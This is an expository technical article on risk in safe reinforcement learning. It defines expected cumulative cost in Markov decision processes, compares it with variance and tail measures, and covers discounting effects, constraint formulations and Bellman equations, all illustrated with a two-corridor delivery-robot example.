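# Risk as expected cumulative cost in sequential decisions: definition, estimation and control

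## Sequential decisions, costs and the meanings of risk

In a sequential decision problem, a decision-maker acts repeatedly, and each action affects both the immediate outcome and the situation the decision-maker faces next. A controller that sets the outflow of a chemical tank faces such a problem, as does a doctor who adjusts a dose from visit to visit. Chance affects every step, so the same strategy can produce good or bad results. One way to measure a strategy's risk is to assign a cost to each harmful step, add up the costs from start to end, and average the total over all possible sequences of events, weighted by their probability. This average, the expected cumulative cost, is a common measure in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error. Researchers in the field also use "risk" for quite different quantities.

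### States, actions and runs

The standard model of sequential decision problems is the Markov decision process (MDP), which came out of operations research in the 1950s.

A robot has to deliver a parcel and can take either of two corridors. The short one takes 5 steps, with a 1% chance of a crash at each. The long one takes 20 steps, with a 0.1% chance at each. A crash ends the trip.

The state is whatever affects what can happen next. Here it is the robot's position or one of two final conditions, delivered and crashed. There are 26 states: the start, 4 points inside the short corridor, 19 inside the long one and the two final conditions. At the start the robot has two actions, one for each corridor; after that it can only continue. A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in each state. For example, "always take the short corridor" and "toss a coin at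 the start" are both policies. A run, often called a trajectory or an episode, is the sequence of states, actions and costs from start to end.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defines an MDP as a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function and a reward function. The transition function gives the probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and the reward function gives the reward $r(s,a)$. A policy $\pi$ picks action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\pi(a \mid s)$. From the start state, the action "short" leads to the first point of the short corridor with probability 0.99 and to the crashed state with probability 0.01.

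The Markov assumption is that the next state and cost depend only on the current state and action. Whether it holds depends on what the modeller includes in the state. If small bumps loosened the robot's wheels and made a later crash more likely, the state would have to include wear as well as position. Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, encountered this problem with a tank that feeds a distillation column. When the state contained only the time, the chance of breaching the limits on the tank's level still depended on earlier outflow settings. They restored the Markov property by adding those past actions to the state.

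### Cumulative cost and its expectation

Let $c_t$ be the cost at step $t$. For the robot it is 1 at the step on which a crash happens and 0 at every other step; a cost of this kind, 1 for a named event and 0 otherwise, is an indicator cost. The cumulative cost of a run $\tau$ is the sum

$$C(\tau)=\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}c_t ,$$

where $T$ is the last step and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma=1$ a cost counts the same whenever it comes. With a smaller $\gamma$ later costs count for less. The expected cumulative cost of a policy averages this over all the runs that the policy could produce:

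$$J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi[C]=\sum_{\tau}\Pr\nolimits_\pi(\tau)\,C(\tau),\qquad \Pr\nolimits_\pi(\tau)=\mu(s_0)\prod_{t}\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t),$$

with $\mu$ the distribution of starting states. The right-hand formula gives the probability of one run: the chance of its start, times the chance of each action, times the chance of each transition. (Where states vary continuously, an integral replaces the sum over runs.)

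Without discounting, the robot's expected cost is its probability of crashing, because the total cost of a run is 1 if it crashes and 0 if it doesn't. That probability is $1-0.99^5$, about 4.9%, for the short corridor and $1-0.999^{20}$, about 2.0%, for the long one. The long corridor therefore has about 40% of the short one's risk, despite having four times as many steps.

Discounting reduces the long corridor's expected cost more than the short one's, because most of the long corridor's crashes come late. With $\gamma=0.9$, the long corridor's expected cost falls from 0.020 to 0.009, and the short corridor's from 0.049 to 0.040. Geibel and Wysotzki point out that the discounted sum can understate the probability of a crash but never overstate it. If the process had a 10% chance of stopping at every step for some unrelated reason, 0.009 would be the chance that the robot crashes in the long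 corridor before such a stop. That may be a sensible quantity in a task with no natural end. For a 20-step trip, the only apparent reason to use it is that some learning algorithms converge more reliably with discounting.

The cost and the reward can have different discount factors. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the usual form, in which the cost of each step lies between 0 and 1, the cost has its own discount factor, and the expected sum must not exceed a threshold. The survey attributes this form's popularity to its similarity to expected cumulative reward, which has the same expression with $r$ in place of $c$.

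### Why cost stays apart from reward

Despite that likeness, Geibel and Wysotzki argue against replacing the cost with a penalty subtracted from the reward whenever something goes wrong. Their example is a chemical plant that may explode if temperature or pressure passes a threshold. The return (the cumulative reward) is the plant's yield, and they find it inappropriate to express an explosion that may kill people in units of yield. They also make the practical objection that a policy trained against a penalty will generally avoid the bad states, but one cannot tell from the penalty how likely the policy is to reach one.

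Suppose the robot loses one point of reward per step and a crash carries a penalty of $K$ points. The short corridor takes 4.9 steps on average and the long one 19.8, counting trips cut short by a crash. The best policy is then to take the short corridor when $K$ is below about 511 and the long one when it is above. A designer who wants a crash chance under 3% therefore has to set $K$ above that threshold, but finding the threshold requires the crash probabilities, which the designer does not know in most real problems. Ray, Achiam and Amodei make the general point in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that there is no mapping from a desired safety specification to the right trade-off that can be checked before running the algorithm. A penalty that is too small produces unsafe behaviour, and one that is too large may prevent the program from learning the task at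 all.

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which Bowling, Martin and colleagues examine in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, conflicts with this. It holds that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. If so, a separate cost is at most a convenience. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) shows that a single reward cannot always replace a cost limit. An MDP with a single reward always has a best policy that doesn't randomise, but in a constrained MDP, which limits one or more expected cumulative costs, the best policy may have to. With a 3% limit, the robot does best to take the short corridor on about 35% of its trips, which uses up the whole allowance. No penalty makes this the only best policy. At $K\approx 511$ the two corridors tie, so every mixture of them scores equally well, including always taking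 the short corridor, which breaks the limit. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) reaches a compatible result for a wider class of goals that includes constrained MDPs. It shows that no reward that depends only on state and action, and stays fixed over time, can express them.

The disagreement is narrower than it looks if the designer needs only deterministic policies. Geibel and Wysotzki themselves show that, with equal discount factors, their weighted sum of value and risk has the same optimal policies as the original reward with a suitable penalty for entering a bad state. With a separate cost, the designer does not have to guess that penalty and has a number to compare with a limit.

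Ray and colleagues also conjecture that costs are easier to reuse across tasks than rewards. A reward for assembling one kind of widget is little help in assembling another product, but a cost for striking a human applies whatever the robot is building. They consider the objection that someone has to specify the cost function too, and could specify it as badly as a reward. They answer that a system can learn costs from human data, as it can rewards. This seems right, but a harm that the cost function leaves out is still missing from the expected cost, however accurately anyone estimates it.

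### Variability, the tail and harmful events

The word "risk" had several meanings long before reinforcement learning researchers used it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several, including an unwanted event, the cause of such an event, its probability, and its statistical expectation value, which is the probability multiplied by a measure of severity. In *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues (2023) mapped 72 papers on safe reinforcement learning and related work from 2017 to 2022 and found no general definition of risk. Researchers in this area mostly measure the variability of the return, the worst part of its distribution, or the occurrence of harmful events.

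Variability usually means variance, a usage that goes back to Harry Markowitz's 1952 work on investment portfolios. García and Fernández point out that variance penalizes unusually good outcomes as well as bad ones, and that it can understate rare but very severe losses. It can also fail to reflect harm at all. A robot that drove into the wall on the first step of every trip would have a cumulative cost of exactly 1 each time, so the variance would be zero. Geibel and Wysotzki found a similar problem in their tank, where the return depended only on how near the outflow stayed to a target. A policy that held the outflow at the target regardless of the tank's level always had the best possible return. An earlier algorithm designed to avoid variability settled on that policy however risk-averse they made it, because the policy's return did not vary.

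Other researchers look only at the high-cost end of the distribution. The value at risk (VaR) at 5% is the smallest cost that at most 5% of runs exceed. The conditional value at risk (CVaR) at 5% is the average cost over the worst 5% of runs. The extreme case is to judge a policy by its worst run. García and Fernández retell an example by Matthias Heger in which one policy has an expected return of 311 and another of 310 (plus the same later reward in both), but the first can fall to 44 while the second never falls below 310. The first policy has the higher expected return, but most people would probably choose the second. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) gives the example of a warehouse where shortages are low on average but could be very large in a rare spike of demand, which a limit on CVaR guards against.

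Tail measures can also miss differences in risk. In both corridors more than 1% of trips end in a crash, so the worst 1% of trips are all crashes. VaR and CVaR at 1% therefore equal 1 for both corridors, although the robot crashes about two and a half times as often in the short one. Tail measures are also harder to handle step by step, because the tail measure of a whole run is not in general the sum of the tail measures of its steps.

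The remaining sense of risk concerns whether something harmful happens. Geibel and Wysotzki define the risk of a policy as the probability that a run reaches an error state, which counts as a failure and ends the run. They tested this on a 36-square grid where a robot's moves went astray 21% of the time and the squares along two edges were error states. The probability of an error could rank the policies there, but a worst-case measure could not, because every policy had the same worst outcome.

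Expected cumulative cost belongs with this last sense. If the cost is 1 when a run-ending event occurs and 0 otherwise, the expected cumulative cost is the probability of that event. If costs are graded by severity, it comes close to the encyclopedia's expectation value. When harm can recur within a run, expected cumulative cost no longer equals the probability of harm, because the sum counts every occurrence. A robot that scrapes the wall ten times on one trip in a hundred has the same expected number of scrapes per trip as one that scrapes it once on one trip in ten, but it is a tenth as likely to scrape the wall at all on a given trip. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) accordingly treats a limit on expected cumulative cost and a limit on the probability of leaving a safe set as different constraints, though a suitable choice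 of cost can make the first imply the second.

### Estimating without a model

The formula for $J_c(\pi)$ contains the transition probabilities $P$. The expected cost is thus a fact about the true process and the policy together: if the floor of the short corridor gets wet and the crash chance per step doubles, the expected cost goes up, whether or not anyone notices. It might seem to follow that one must know $P$, or at least fit it from data, to find the expected cost. But every run is already a draw from the distribution $\Pr_\pi(\tau)$. Runs that are likely under $P$ turn up often and unlikely ones seldom, so a plain average over $N$ observed runs applies the right weights by itself:

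$$\hat J_c(\pi)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}C(\tau_n).$$

Someone who watches the robot make 1,000 trips down the short corridor will see about 49 crashes and can put the expected cost near 0.049, without knowing that the chance per step is 1% or even how many steps the corridor has. Methods that use observed transitions and costs in this way, without knowing or fitting the transition probabilities, are called model-free. Mestres and colleagues, who assume throughout that the transition function is unknown, note that averages over independent runs of a policy are unbiased, meaning that any one estimate may be too high or too low but the errors average to zero. Geibel and Wysotzki checked their tank controllers the same way, with 1,000 test runs for each learned policy.

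Estimating expected cost without a model requires data, because an observer can only average costs that have occurred. García and Fernández remark that learning methods that estimate the probability of error states have to visit those states repeatedly, which for a helicopter means repeated crashes. Most researchers therefore collect their runs in a simulator. The method is still model-free, because the learner uses only the simulator's output and not its equations, but it estimates the expected cost in the simulator. That estimate applies to the real corridor only to the extent that simulated crashes happen as often as real ones.

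## How the probability of a bad event becomes an expected sum of costs

If a robot's trip ends at the first crash, the expected number of crashes per trip equals the probability of a crash. Geibel and Wysotzki generalize this to any process with error states by defining a cost whose expected sum is the probability of failure. A learner can then apply existing reinforcement learning methods for expected sums of reward to that probability.

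### Error states and a cost on leaving them

Geibel and Wysotzki start from a set of error states, $\Phi$, and a separate set of harmless end states, $\Gamma$. The robot has one of each, "crashed" and "delivered". The risk of a policy $\pi$ from a state $x$ is the probability that the run ever reaches an error state:

$$\rho^{\pi}(x)=\Pr\nolimits_\pi\left(x_i\in\Phi \text{ for some } i \mid x_0=x\right).$$

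It equals 1 if $x$ is itself an error state and 0 if $x$ is a harmless end state.

This definition refers to a whole run, but a reinforcement learner receives its signals step by step. To connect the two, Geibel and Wysotzki add an artificial absorbing state $\eta$, which the process never leaves once it enters. Every end state, harmful or not, leads to $\eta$ at the next step. The move from an error state to $\eta$ costs 1, and every other move costs 0. If the robot crashes on its third step in the short corridor, its costs are 0, 0, 0, 1 and then zeros forever. If it delivers the parcel, all its costs are 0.

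The extra state ensures that a failed run incurs a cost of 1 exactly once. If the process instead stayed in the error state and incurred that cost at every step, the sum would grow without bound. Applying the cost when the process leaves the error state also gives the correct risk of 1 for a run that starts in one. Such a run never enters the error state, so a cost applied on entry would give it a risk of 0. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) achieves the same result with two unsafe states. A failed run passes once through the first, which has a cost of 1, and then remains in the second, which has a cost of 0.

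The proof is short. Let $C$ be the undiscounted sum of costs in a run. It is 1 if the run reaches an error state and 0 otherwise, so

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[C]=1\cdot\Pr(C=1)+0\cdot\Pr(C=0)=\Pr(C=1)=\rho^{\pi}(x).$$

The argument holds for any process dynamics and any policy, as long as the total cost is 1 for every run that fails and 0 for every other run.

In an MDP the risk also obeys a recursion: from any state that does not end the run, it is the average of the risks of the possible next states, weighted by their probability. With $m$ steps of the short corridor still to go, the robot's risk is

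$$\rho_m = 0.01\times 1 + 0.99\,\rho_{m-1},\qquad \rho_0=0.$$

Working back from the far end gives 0.0100, 0.0199, 0.0297, 0.0394 and finally 0.0490, the same as $1-0.99^5$. For the long corridor the recursion gives 0.0198.

Geibel and Wysotzki want this number to compare it with a threshold $\omega$, the highest risk the user will accept. A penalty in the reward would not supply it. They hold that a controller generally cannot avoid error states altogether, and they look for the policy with the best return among those whose risk stays within $\omega$, not the policy with the least risk.

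Another reason to keep the cost separate is that failure ends the run, which can increase the total reward. If the only reward is for reaching a goal, failure forfeits it, so the reward already discourages failure. But the robot loses a point of reward per step, so judged on reward alone, it gains by crashing early and avoiding the remaining losses. In Geibel and Wysotzki's tank task, too, every step's reward is zero or negative, so a run that ends early gives up no reward. A separate cost records the failure whether the reward discourages it or not.

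### Discounted risk

With a discount factor below 1, a failing run no longer contributes 1 to the average. It contributes $\gamma^T$, where $T$ is the step at which it pays. The discounted risk is therefore the true risk multiplied by the average of $\gamma^T$ over the runs that fail:

$$\rho_\gamma=\rho\cdot\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{T}\mid\text{failure}\right].$$

If the robot pays at the step on which it crashes, and the first step is undiscounted, a corridor of $n$ steps with crash chance $p$ has discounted risk

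$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t\,p\,(1-p)^t = p\,\frac{1-(\gamma(1-p))^n}{1-\gamma(1-p)}.$$

At $\gamma=0.9$ the discounted figures, 0.0402 and 0.0087, are 82% of the true risk in the short corridor and only 44% in the long one. A crash on the twentieth step counts for 0.135 of a crash on the first. (In Geibel and Wysotzki's version the charge comes one step later, which multiplies both figures by another 0.9.)

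Discounting can reverse the order of two policies. If the crash chance in the long corridor were 0.3% per step, the robot would crash on 5.8% of its trips there, compared with 4.9% in the short corridor. The discounted figures would be 0.026 for the long corridor and 0.040 for the short one, so the more dangerous corridor would look much safer.

Discounting also shrinks estimates of success. In *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026) study the probability of reaching a target without first entering an unsafe state. With a discount factor of 0.99, a policy that is certain to arrive safely after 500 steps would score only 0.0066. They argue that tuning $\gamma$ cannot remove this effect, and they correct for it with a compensation factor, the average of $\gamma^T$ over successful runs.

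Without correction, the discounted value underestimates the true probability. This is safe for success, because if the discounted value is above the required probability, the true probability is too. Pan and colleagues use the discounted value as a certificate for this reason. For failure, the underestimate is dangerous because it can hide a risk above the limit. With $\gamma=0.9$ and a 1% limit on discounted risk, the long corridor passes with 0.0087, although the robot crashes on 2% of its trips there.

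Dividing the discounted expected number of violations by the smallest weight that any step receives gives an upper bound on the risk. Mestres and colleagues show that the probability of a violation is at most $\gamma^{-T}$ times that discounted number, where $T$ is now the last step of the run. For the long corridor, the bound is $0.0087/0.9^{19}$, or about 0.065. The discounted figure alone therefore places the true risk between 0.0087 and 0.065, a wide range for a 20-step trip. Geibel and Wysotzki suggest a simpler remedy, which is to learn with the discounted risk where convergence requires it, but also keep an undiscounted estimate for each state and check that estimate against the limit.

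Discounted risk is still an exact probability if $1-\gamma$ is the chance that the process stops at any given step, a reading that Geibel and Wysotzki take from Dimitri Bertsekas. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* proves the identity behind it:

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{h=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{h}\,\Pr(\text{failure by step }h)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}c_t\right].$$

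The left side averages the probability of failure up to a random last step, which equals $h$ with probability $(1-\gamma)\gamma^h$. A cost at step $t$ counts when the last step is $t$ or later. This has probability $\gamma^t$, which is the cost's weight on the right side. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) uses the same link to connect safety requirements for finite runs with those for infinite discounted ones.

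At $\gamma=0.9$ the process lasts 10 steps on average, and only 13.5% of runs reach a twentieth step. This interpretation is natural for a machine that its owner may withdraw from service at any time, provided that the chance of withdrawal at each step is $1-\gamma$. Otherwise the discounted figure is a weighted score, not the probability of an actual event.

### Counting violations when the run continues

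If the run continues after an unsafe step and each such step costs 1, as in *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints* (2020), the sum is $N$, the number of violations in the run. Its expectation is then only an upper bound on the probability of having any:

$$\Pr(N\ge 1)\;\le\;\sum_t \Pr(\text{step } t \text{ is unsafe})\;=\;\mathbb{E}[N].$$

The first step is Boole's inequality, which bounds the probability that at least one of several events happens by the sum of their probabilities. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* traces its use here to Ono and colleagues. Because a limit on the probability of ever being unsafe is hard to handle directly, they replaced it with a limit on the expected number of unsafe steps. The replacement is conservative. Any policy that satisfies it also satisfies the original limit, but it excludes some policies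 that the original would allow.

How much it excludes depends on whether violations cluster, because

$$\mathbb{E}[N]=\Pr(N\ge1)\cdot\mathbb{E}[N\mid N\ge1].$$

If the robot bumps the wall and continues, with the same chance of a bump at every step, the expected number of bumps is 0.050 in the short corridor and 0.020 in the long one. These numbers are close to the probabilities of at least one bump because few trips have more than one. If a robot that touches the wall instead scrapes along it to the end of the corridor, the probability of touching the wall stays at 0.049 and 0.020, but the expected number of scraping steps is 0.148 in the short corridor and 0.209 in the long one. The long corridor is now the worse choice by expected count, although the robot is less than half as likely to touch the wall there. Ranking the corridors by this count may be right if the damage grows with every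 step of scraping, but it is misleading if the first touch does all the harm.

Researchers often set the cost limit so high that it implies nothing about the probability of a violation. *OmniSafe* (2023), which introduces a software library for safe reinforcement learning, uses a limit of 25 in its tests on Safety-Gymnasium, a suite of simulated robot tasks. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the same limit. With an indicator cost and runs of 1,000 steps, a policy meets this limit if it commits 25 violations in every run, or if it commits 1,000 in one run out of 40 and none in the other 39. Boole's inequality shows only that the probability of a violation is at most 25, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

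The *OmniSafe* results illustrate the first kind of policy. Some of the algorithms stop a run once its violations exceed a set range, and their reported average cost is sometimes exactly 25.00. If the rule caps each run's cost at 25, the average can be 25.00 only if practically every run reached the cap.

To guarantee that at most a share $\delta$ of runs contain a violation, the limit on the expected count has to be $\delta$ itself, well below 1. Mestres and colleagues write this as a charge of $1-\delta/(T+1)$ for an unsafe step and $-\delta/(T+1)$ for a safe one, over $T+1$ steps, and require the expected sum to be at most zero. Without discounting, the guarantee is exact. With discounting it weakens from $\delta$ to $\delta\kappa$, where

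$$\kappa=\frac{1-\gamma^{T+1}}{(T+1)(1-\gamma)\gamma^{T}}.$$

Their humanoid robot trains in episodes of 500 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, $\kappa$ is then about 30, so a limit designed for a 1% risk would guarantee only that the risk is below about 30%. The actual risk may be far lower, but the theorem does not prove it. A designer can restore the full guarantee by dividing the allowance by $\kappa$, which makes the limit much stricter.

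Mestres and colleagues found that constraining the probability directly tended to stall learning, possibly because each run yields only a single yes or no. They trained instead with a discounted cost that rises smoothly as the robot nears the edge of the safe set, and then reported the share of episodes with at least one violation. This seems sensible, because the cost gives the learner more information and the designer cares about the share of episodes with a violation.

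The expected number of bad events is zero exactly when the probability of one is zero, because costs that are never negative can average zero only if practically every run has a total of zero. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves the corresponding result for each state. *SB-TRPO* (2025) accordingly sets the cost limit to 0 for the algorithms it compares, and considers the probability of safety as well as the average cost. But *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) reports that in training with a limit near zero, the learner often either fails to improve or still ends up with a positive cost. In runs of thousands of steps, the limit is easy to break and it is hard to tell which action caused the violation.

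One can also recover the exact probability without ending the run. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (2024) adds a label to each state showing whether the task has already failed. If the cost is 1 when the label changes to "failed" and 0 at every other step, the total is again either 0 or 1, however long the robot scrapes along the wall, so Geibel and Wysotzki's proof still applies.

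### Severity and several kinds of harm

An indicator cost treats all failures alike. To distinguish them, a designer can charge $w_k$ for harm of kind $k$. If each kind can happen at most once in a run, the undiscounted sum has expectation

$$\mathbb{E}[C]=\sum_k w_k\Pr(\text{harm } k).$$

Suppose a crash in the short corridor does €200 of damage, while the long corridor runs beside a stairwell and a crash there costs €1,000. The expected loss per trip is then €9.80 in the short corridor and €19.80 in the long one. The long corridor has the lower crash probability but about twice the expected loss.

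*Deep reinforcement learning driven inspection and maintenance planning* (2020) defines risk for deteriorating structures as the expected cumulative cost of damage over the structure's life cycle. It also treats the special case in which only failure has a cost, fixed at $c_F$. The expected cost of each step is then $c_F$ times the increase in the probability of failure during that step. Without discounting, the total expected cost is $c_F$ times the probability of failure over the structure's whole life, because the increases add up to that probability. When $c_F=1$, this total equals Geibel and Wysotzki's risk.

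With graded costs, one can no longer read the probability of harm off the result. An expected loss of €10 could be a 5% chance of losing €200 or a 1% chance of losing €1,000, and policies with equal averages can differ greatly in their worst runs. But as long as no cost is negative, Markov's inequality still gives a ceiling:

$$\Pr(C\ge w)\le \mathbb{E}[C]/w.$$

A policy with an expected loss of €10 loses €1,000 or more on at most 1% of its trips. Setting $w=1$ gives the bound on violation counts.

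The survey of constraint formulations notes that its theorems, too, depend on costs not being negative. If harmless steps could earn credit, a long and mostly careful run could pay for an accident. (The negative charge for safe steps in Mestres and colleagues' formula is not a credit of this kind. It subtracts the same constant from every step, which only moves the limit.)

Adding injuries to repair bills in one cost function requires someone to choose the weights, and it raises the same problem as putting yield and human lives in one unit. The usual alternative is to keep the costs separate. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) gives the general form, in which each cost $c_i$ has its own limit $\epsilon_i$ and a policy must satisfy all of them. For example, a hospital might accept a robot that bumps into furniture on up to 3% of its trips but into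 a patient on no more than 0.01%. A weighted sum would let the robot offset extra collisions with patients by hitting furniture less often, but with separate limits the patient limit applies however rarely the robot hits furniture.

Geibel and Wysotzki instead combined the requirements into a single risk in the full version of their tank problem. The tank's level and the concentrations of two substances each had a permitted range, and any state outside one of these ranges was an error state. The risk is then the probability that anything goes wrong, which may be what the plant's owner wants to know, but it doesn't show which requirement the controller tends to break. Separate limits can also give a guarantee about the whole, through Boole's inequality. If the controller breaks each of the three requirements in at most 2% of runs, it breaks at least one of them in at most 6%.

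### Limits on sums, probabilities and single steps

After settling on the costs, a designer must still decide which feature of them to limit. The survey of constraint formulations compares seven common choices, and Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez divide a similar set into cumulative constraints, which apply to a whole run, and instantaneous ones, which apply to each step. The two policies that both met the limit of 25 illustrate the differences. In the table, the first policy commits 25 violations at random steps of every 1,000-step run, and the second commits a violation at every step of one run in 40.

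| Quantity that the designer limits | 25 violations in every run | 1,000 violations in one run of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected violations per run | 25 | 25 |
| Expected violations per step, over the whole run | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Expected cost at any given step | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Probability of at least one violation | 1 | 0.025 |
| Probability of more than 25 violations | 0 | 0.025 |
| Most violations in any run | 25 | 1,000 |
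| Highest cost at any step of any run | 1 | 1 |

Limits on the first three quantities cannot distinguish the two policies. The second policy does better under a limit on the probability of any violation, and the first does better under a limit on the probability of more than 25. The last two rows correspond to what the survey calls almost-sure constraints, which must hold with probability 1. An almost-sure limit of 25 on the total excludes the second policy, and a ban on violations at any step excludes both.

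How strict a limit on the expected cost at each step is depends on what the expectation averages over. In the survey's version, it averages over everything that could have happened by that step, so the 39 good runs bring down the average. Zhang and colleagues take the expected cost given the current state. If the state shows that the robot is in its bad run, the expected cost there is 1, and a limit of 0.025 excludes the policy. They also point out that a limit of $(1-\gamma)d$ in every state is enough to keep the discounted sum below $d$, because the weights $\gamma^t$ add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$. This limit is not necessary, since a policy can incur most of its cost in a few states and still keep to the total.

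The suitable form of limit depends on the harm. Zhang and colleagues recommend limiting the total for harms such as energy consumption, and limiting each step to avoid accidents. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez also use energy to illustrate a cumulative constraint, with an electric car that must not use more than its battery holds before it reaches a charging station. But limiting the expected total doesn't ensure this, because a car whose average consumption equals its battery's capacity may well run flat on about half its trips. An expected total is useful to a fleet owner who wants to limit the expected electricity bill, but the driver needs a limit on consumption in each trip or on the probability of exceeding the capacity.

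Limits on totals and limits on steps are connected through the remaining budget. Let $\xi$ be the most that any run may cost, and let $\eta_h$ (unrelated to the absorbing state) be the budget left before step $h$. The survey defines it by

$$\eta_0=\xi,\qquad \eta_{h+1}=\frac{\eta_h-c_h}{\gamma}.$$

The run's total cost stays within $\xi$ exactly when no step costs more than the budget left at that step. A robot that may scrape the wall three times starts with a budget of 3 and loses 1 with each scrape, so after the third scrape only steps with zero cost are admissible. This argument, too, fails if costs can be negative, because a run could then exceed $\xi$ partway through and still finish within it.

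The survey concludes that constraints on single steps are promising, and describes them as easier to handle than cumulative ones in both theory and practice. Zhang and colleagues are more doubtful about enforcing them directly, because some of a robot's actions have effects many steps later, and the robot may be unable to leave a dangerous state in a single step. For example, if a racing car needs 20 steps to brake for an obstacle, a limit on the cost of the step at which it hits the obstacle can't prevent the collision.

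They address this by limiting the cost critic at every state the policy visits. The cost critic is a learned estimate of the expected cumulative cost from that state onward, and the limit is 0.1 in all their tasks. This limit accounts for future violations, but discounting gives more distant ones less weight. At a discount factor of 0.99, a critic value of 0.1 is compatible with a 27% chance of a violation 100 steps later.

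In practice, the choice of formulation may depend on the available software. According to the survey, the algorithms in widely used open-source libraries mostly handle either the expected cumulative cost or an almost-sure limit on the total cost.

### What the state has to contain

The recursion relies on the Markov property, although the proof that the expected sum equals the probability of failure does not. Suppose the robot can reach the short corridor over a smooth floor or over rubble, and rubble loosens its wheels. The chance of a crash in the corridor is 2% after the smooth floor and 8% after rubble. If the state records only position, both routes lead to the same state at the corridor's entrance. A learner that has tried them equally often will estimate the risk there at 5% and pass that figure back to both routes. Under a 6% limit, both would seem acceptable, and the recursion could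 not favour the smooth floor.

A state can also contain enough information to predict the reward but not the cost. In Geibel and Wysotzki's tank problem, the reward depended only on the outflow the controller chose, so the time alone was enough to predict the reward but not a breach. To remedy this, they added the past outflows to the state, but by the last step the controller had to take 15 of them into account.

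The same requirement applies to anything the designer adds to the costs or limits. If only the first violation costs 1, the state must record whether one has already happened. If each run has a budget, the state must include how much of it is left.

Averaging the total cost of complete runs requires none of this, because it does not use the recursion. After enough trips over the rubble, the average will be close to 8%, whatever the state leaves out.

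## Why expectations split over time and tail measures do not

The recursion for the robot's crash risk is a special case of the Bellman equation, which every expected cumulative cost satisfies in an MDP. One can use it to find a policy's expected cost, or the policy with the lowest expected cost, by working back from the end of the run one step at a time. CVaR satisfies no such equation on the original states, because the action that is best when judged from the start of a run may be worse than another when judged halfway through.

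### The Bellman equation for expected cost

Let $V^\pi(s)$ be the expected cumulative cost of policy $\pi$ from state $s$ onward, and let $C_t$ be the cost of one run from step $t$ onward. Then $C_t=c_t+\gamma C_{t+1}$. By the law of total expectation, one can compute an average by dividing the possibilities into cases, averaging within each case, and then averaging the results, weighted by the probability of each case. If each case is an action together with the state that follows it, this gives

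$$\mathbb{E}[C_t\mid s_t=s]=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\Big(c(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\mathbb{E}[C_{t+1}\mid s_t=s,a_t=a,s_{t+1}=s']\Big),$$

where $c(s,a)$ is the average cost of action $a$ in state $s$. By the Markov property, the expectation on the right depends only on $s'$, so it equals $V^\pi(s')$. The result is the Bellman equation:

$$V^\pi(s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\Big(c(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^\pi(s')\Big).$$

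(If the number of remaining steps matters, the state has to include it.) To find the lowest expected cost, one replaces the average over actions with a minimum:

$$V^*(s)=\min_a\Big(c(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^*(s')\Big).$$

One can minimise expected cost separately in each state because a weighted average never rises when one of its terms falls. Lowering the expected cost from a later state therefore cannot raise it from an earlier one. With 20 states and two actions in each, there are $2^{20}$ deterministic policies, more than a million. If no run returns to a state it has left, working backward through the states, a method called dynamic programming, takes only 20 comparisons.

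### Occupancy measures

One can also add up the expected cost by state and action instead of by time. The occupancy measure of a policy is the expected number of visits, discounted if the costs are, that it pays to each state and action:

$$d_\pi(s,a)=\sum_t\gamma^t\Pr\nolimits_\pi(s_t=s,a_t=a),\qquad J_c(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}d_\pi(s,a)\,c(s,a).$$

The second formula is the definition of expected cost with the order of summation changed. In the short corridor, the robot's expected visits to the five positions are 1, 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96, which sum to 4.90. Each visit costs 0.01 on average, so the expected cost is again 0.049.

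Expected cost is linear in the occupancy measure. If the robot picks one of two policies at random before each trip, its occupancy measure is the weighted average of the two policies' measures, so its expected cost is the weighted average of their expected costs. That is why taking the short corridor on about 35% of trips reaches a 3% limit. The occupancy measures that policies can produce also satisfy linear equations, because visits to a state must equal starts there plus discounted arrivals. A linear programme can therefore find the best policy under a cost limit.

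Two policies with the same occupancy measure can have different tails in their cost distributions. Suppose a robot passes through two doorways, and at each it can hurry and scrape the frame, at a cost of 1, or go slowly at no cost. Under one policy, the robot tosses a coin before the first doorway and does the same thing at both. Under another, it tosses a new coin at each doorway. The robot hurries through each doorway half the time under both policies, so they have the same occupancy measure and the same expected cost of 1. But with a single toss, it scrapes the frame twice on half its trips, so the worst half of trips has an average cost of 2. With two tosses, it scrapes the frame twice on a quarter of its trips and once on half of them, so the worst half has an average cost of 1.5.

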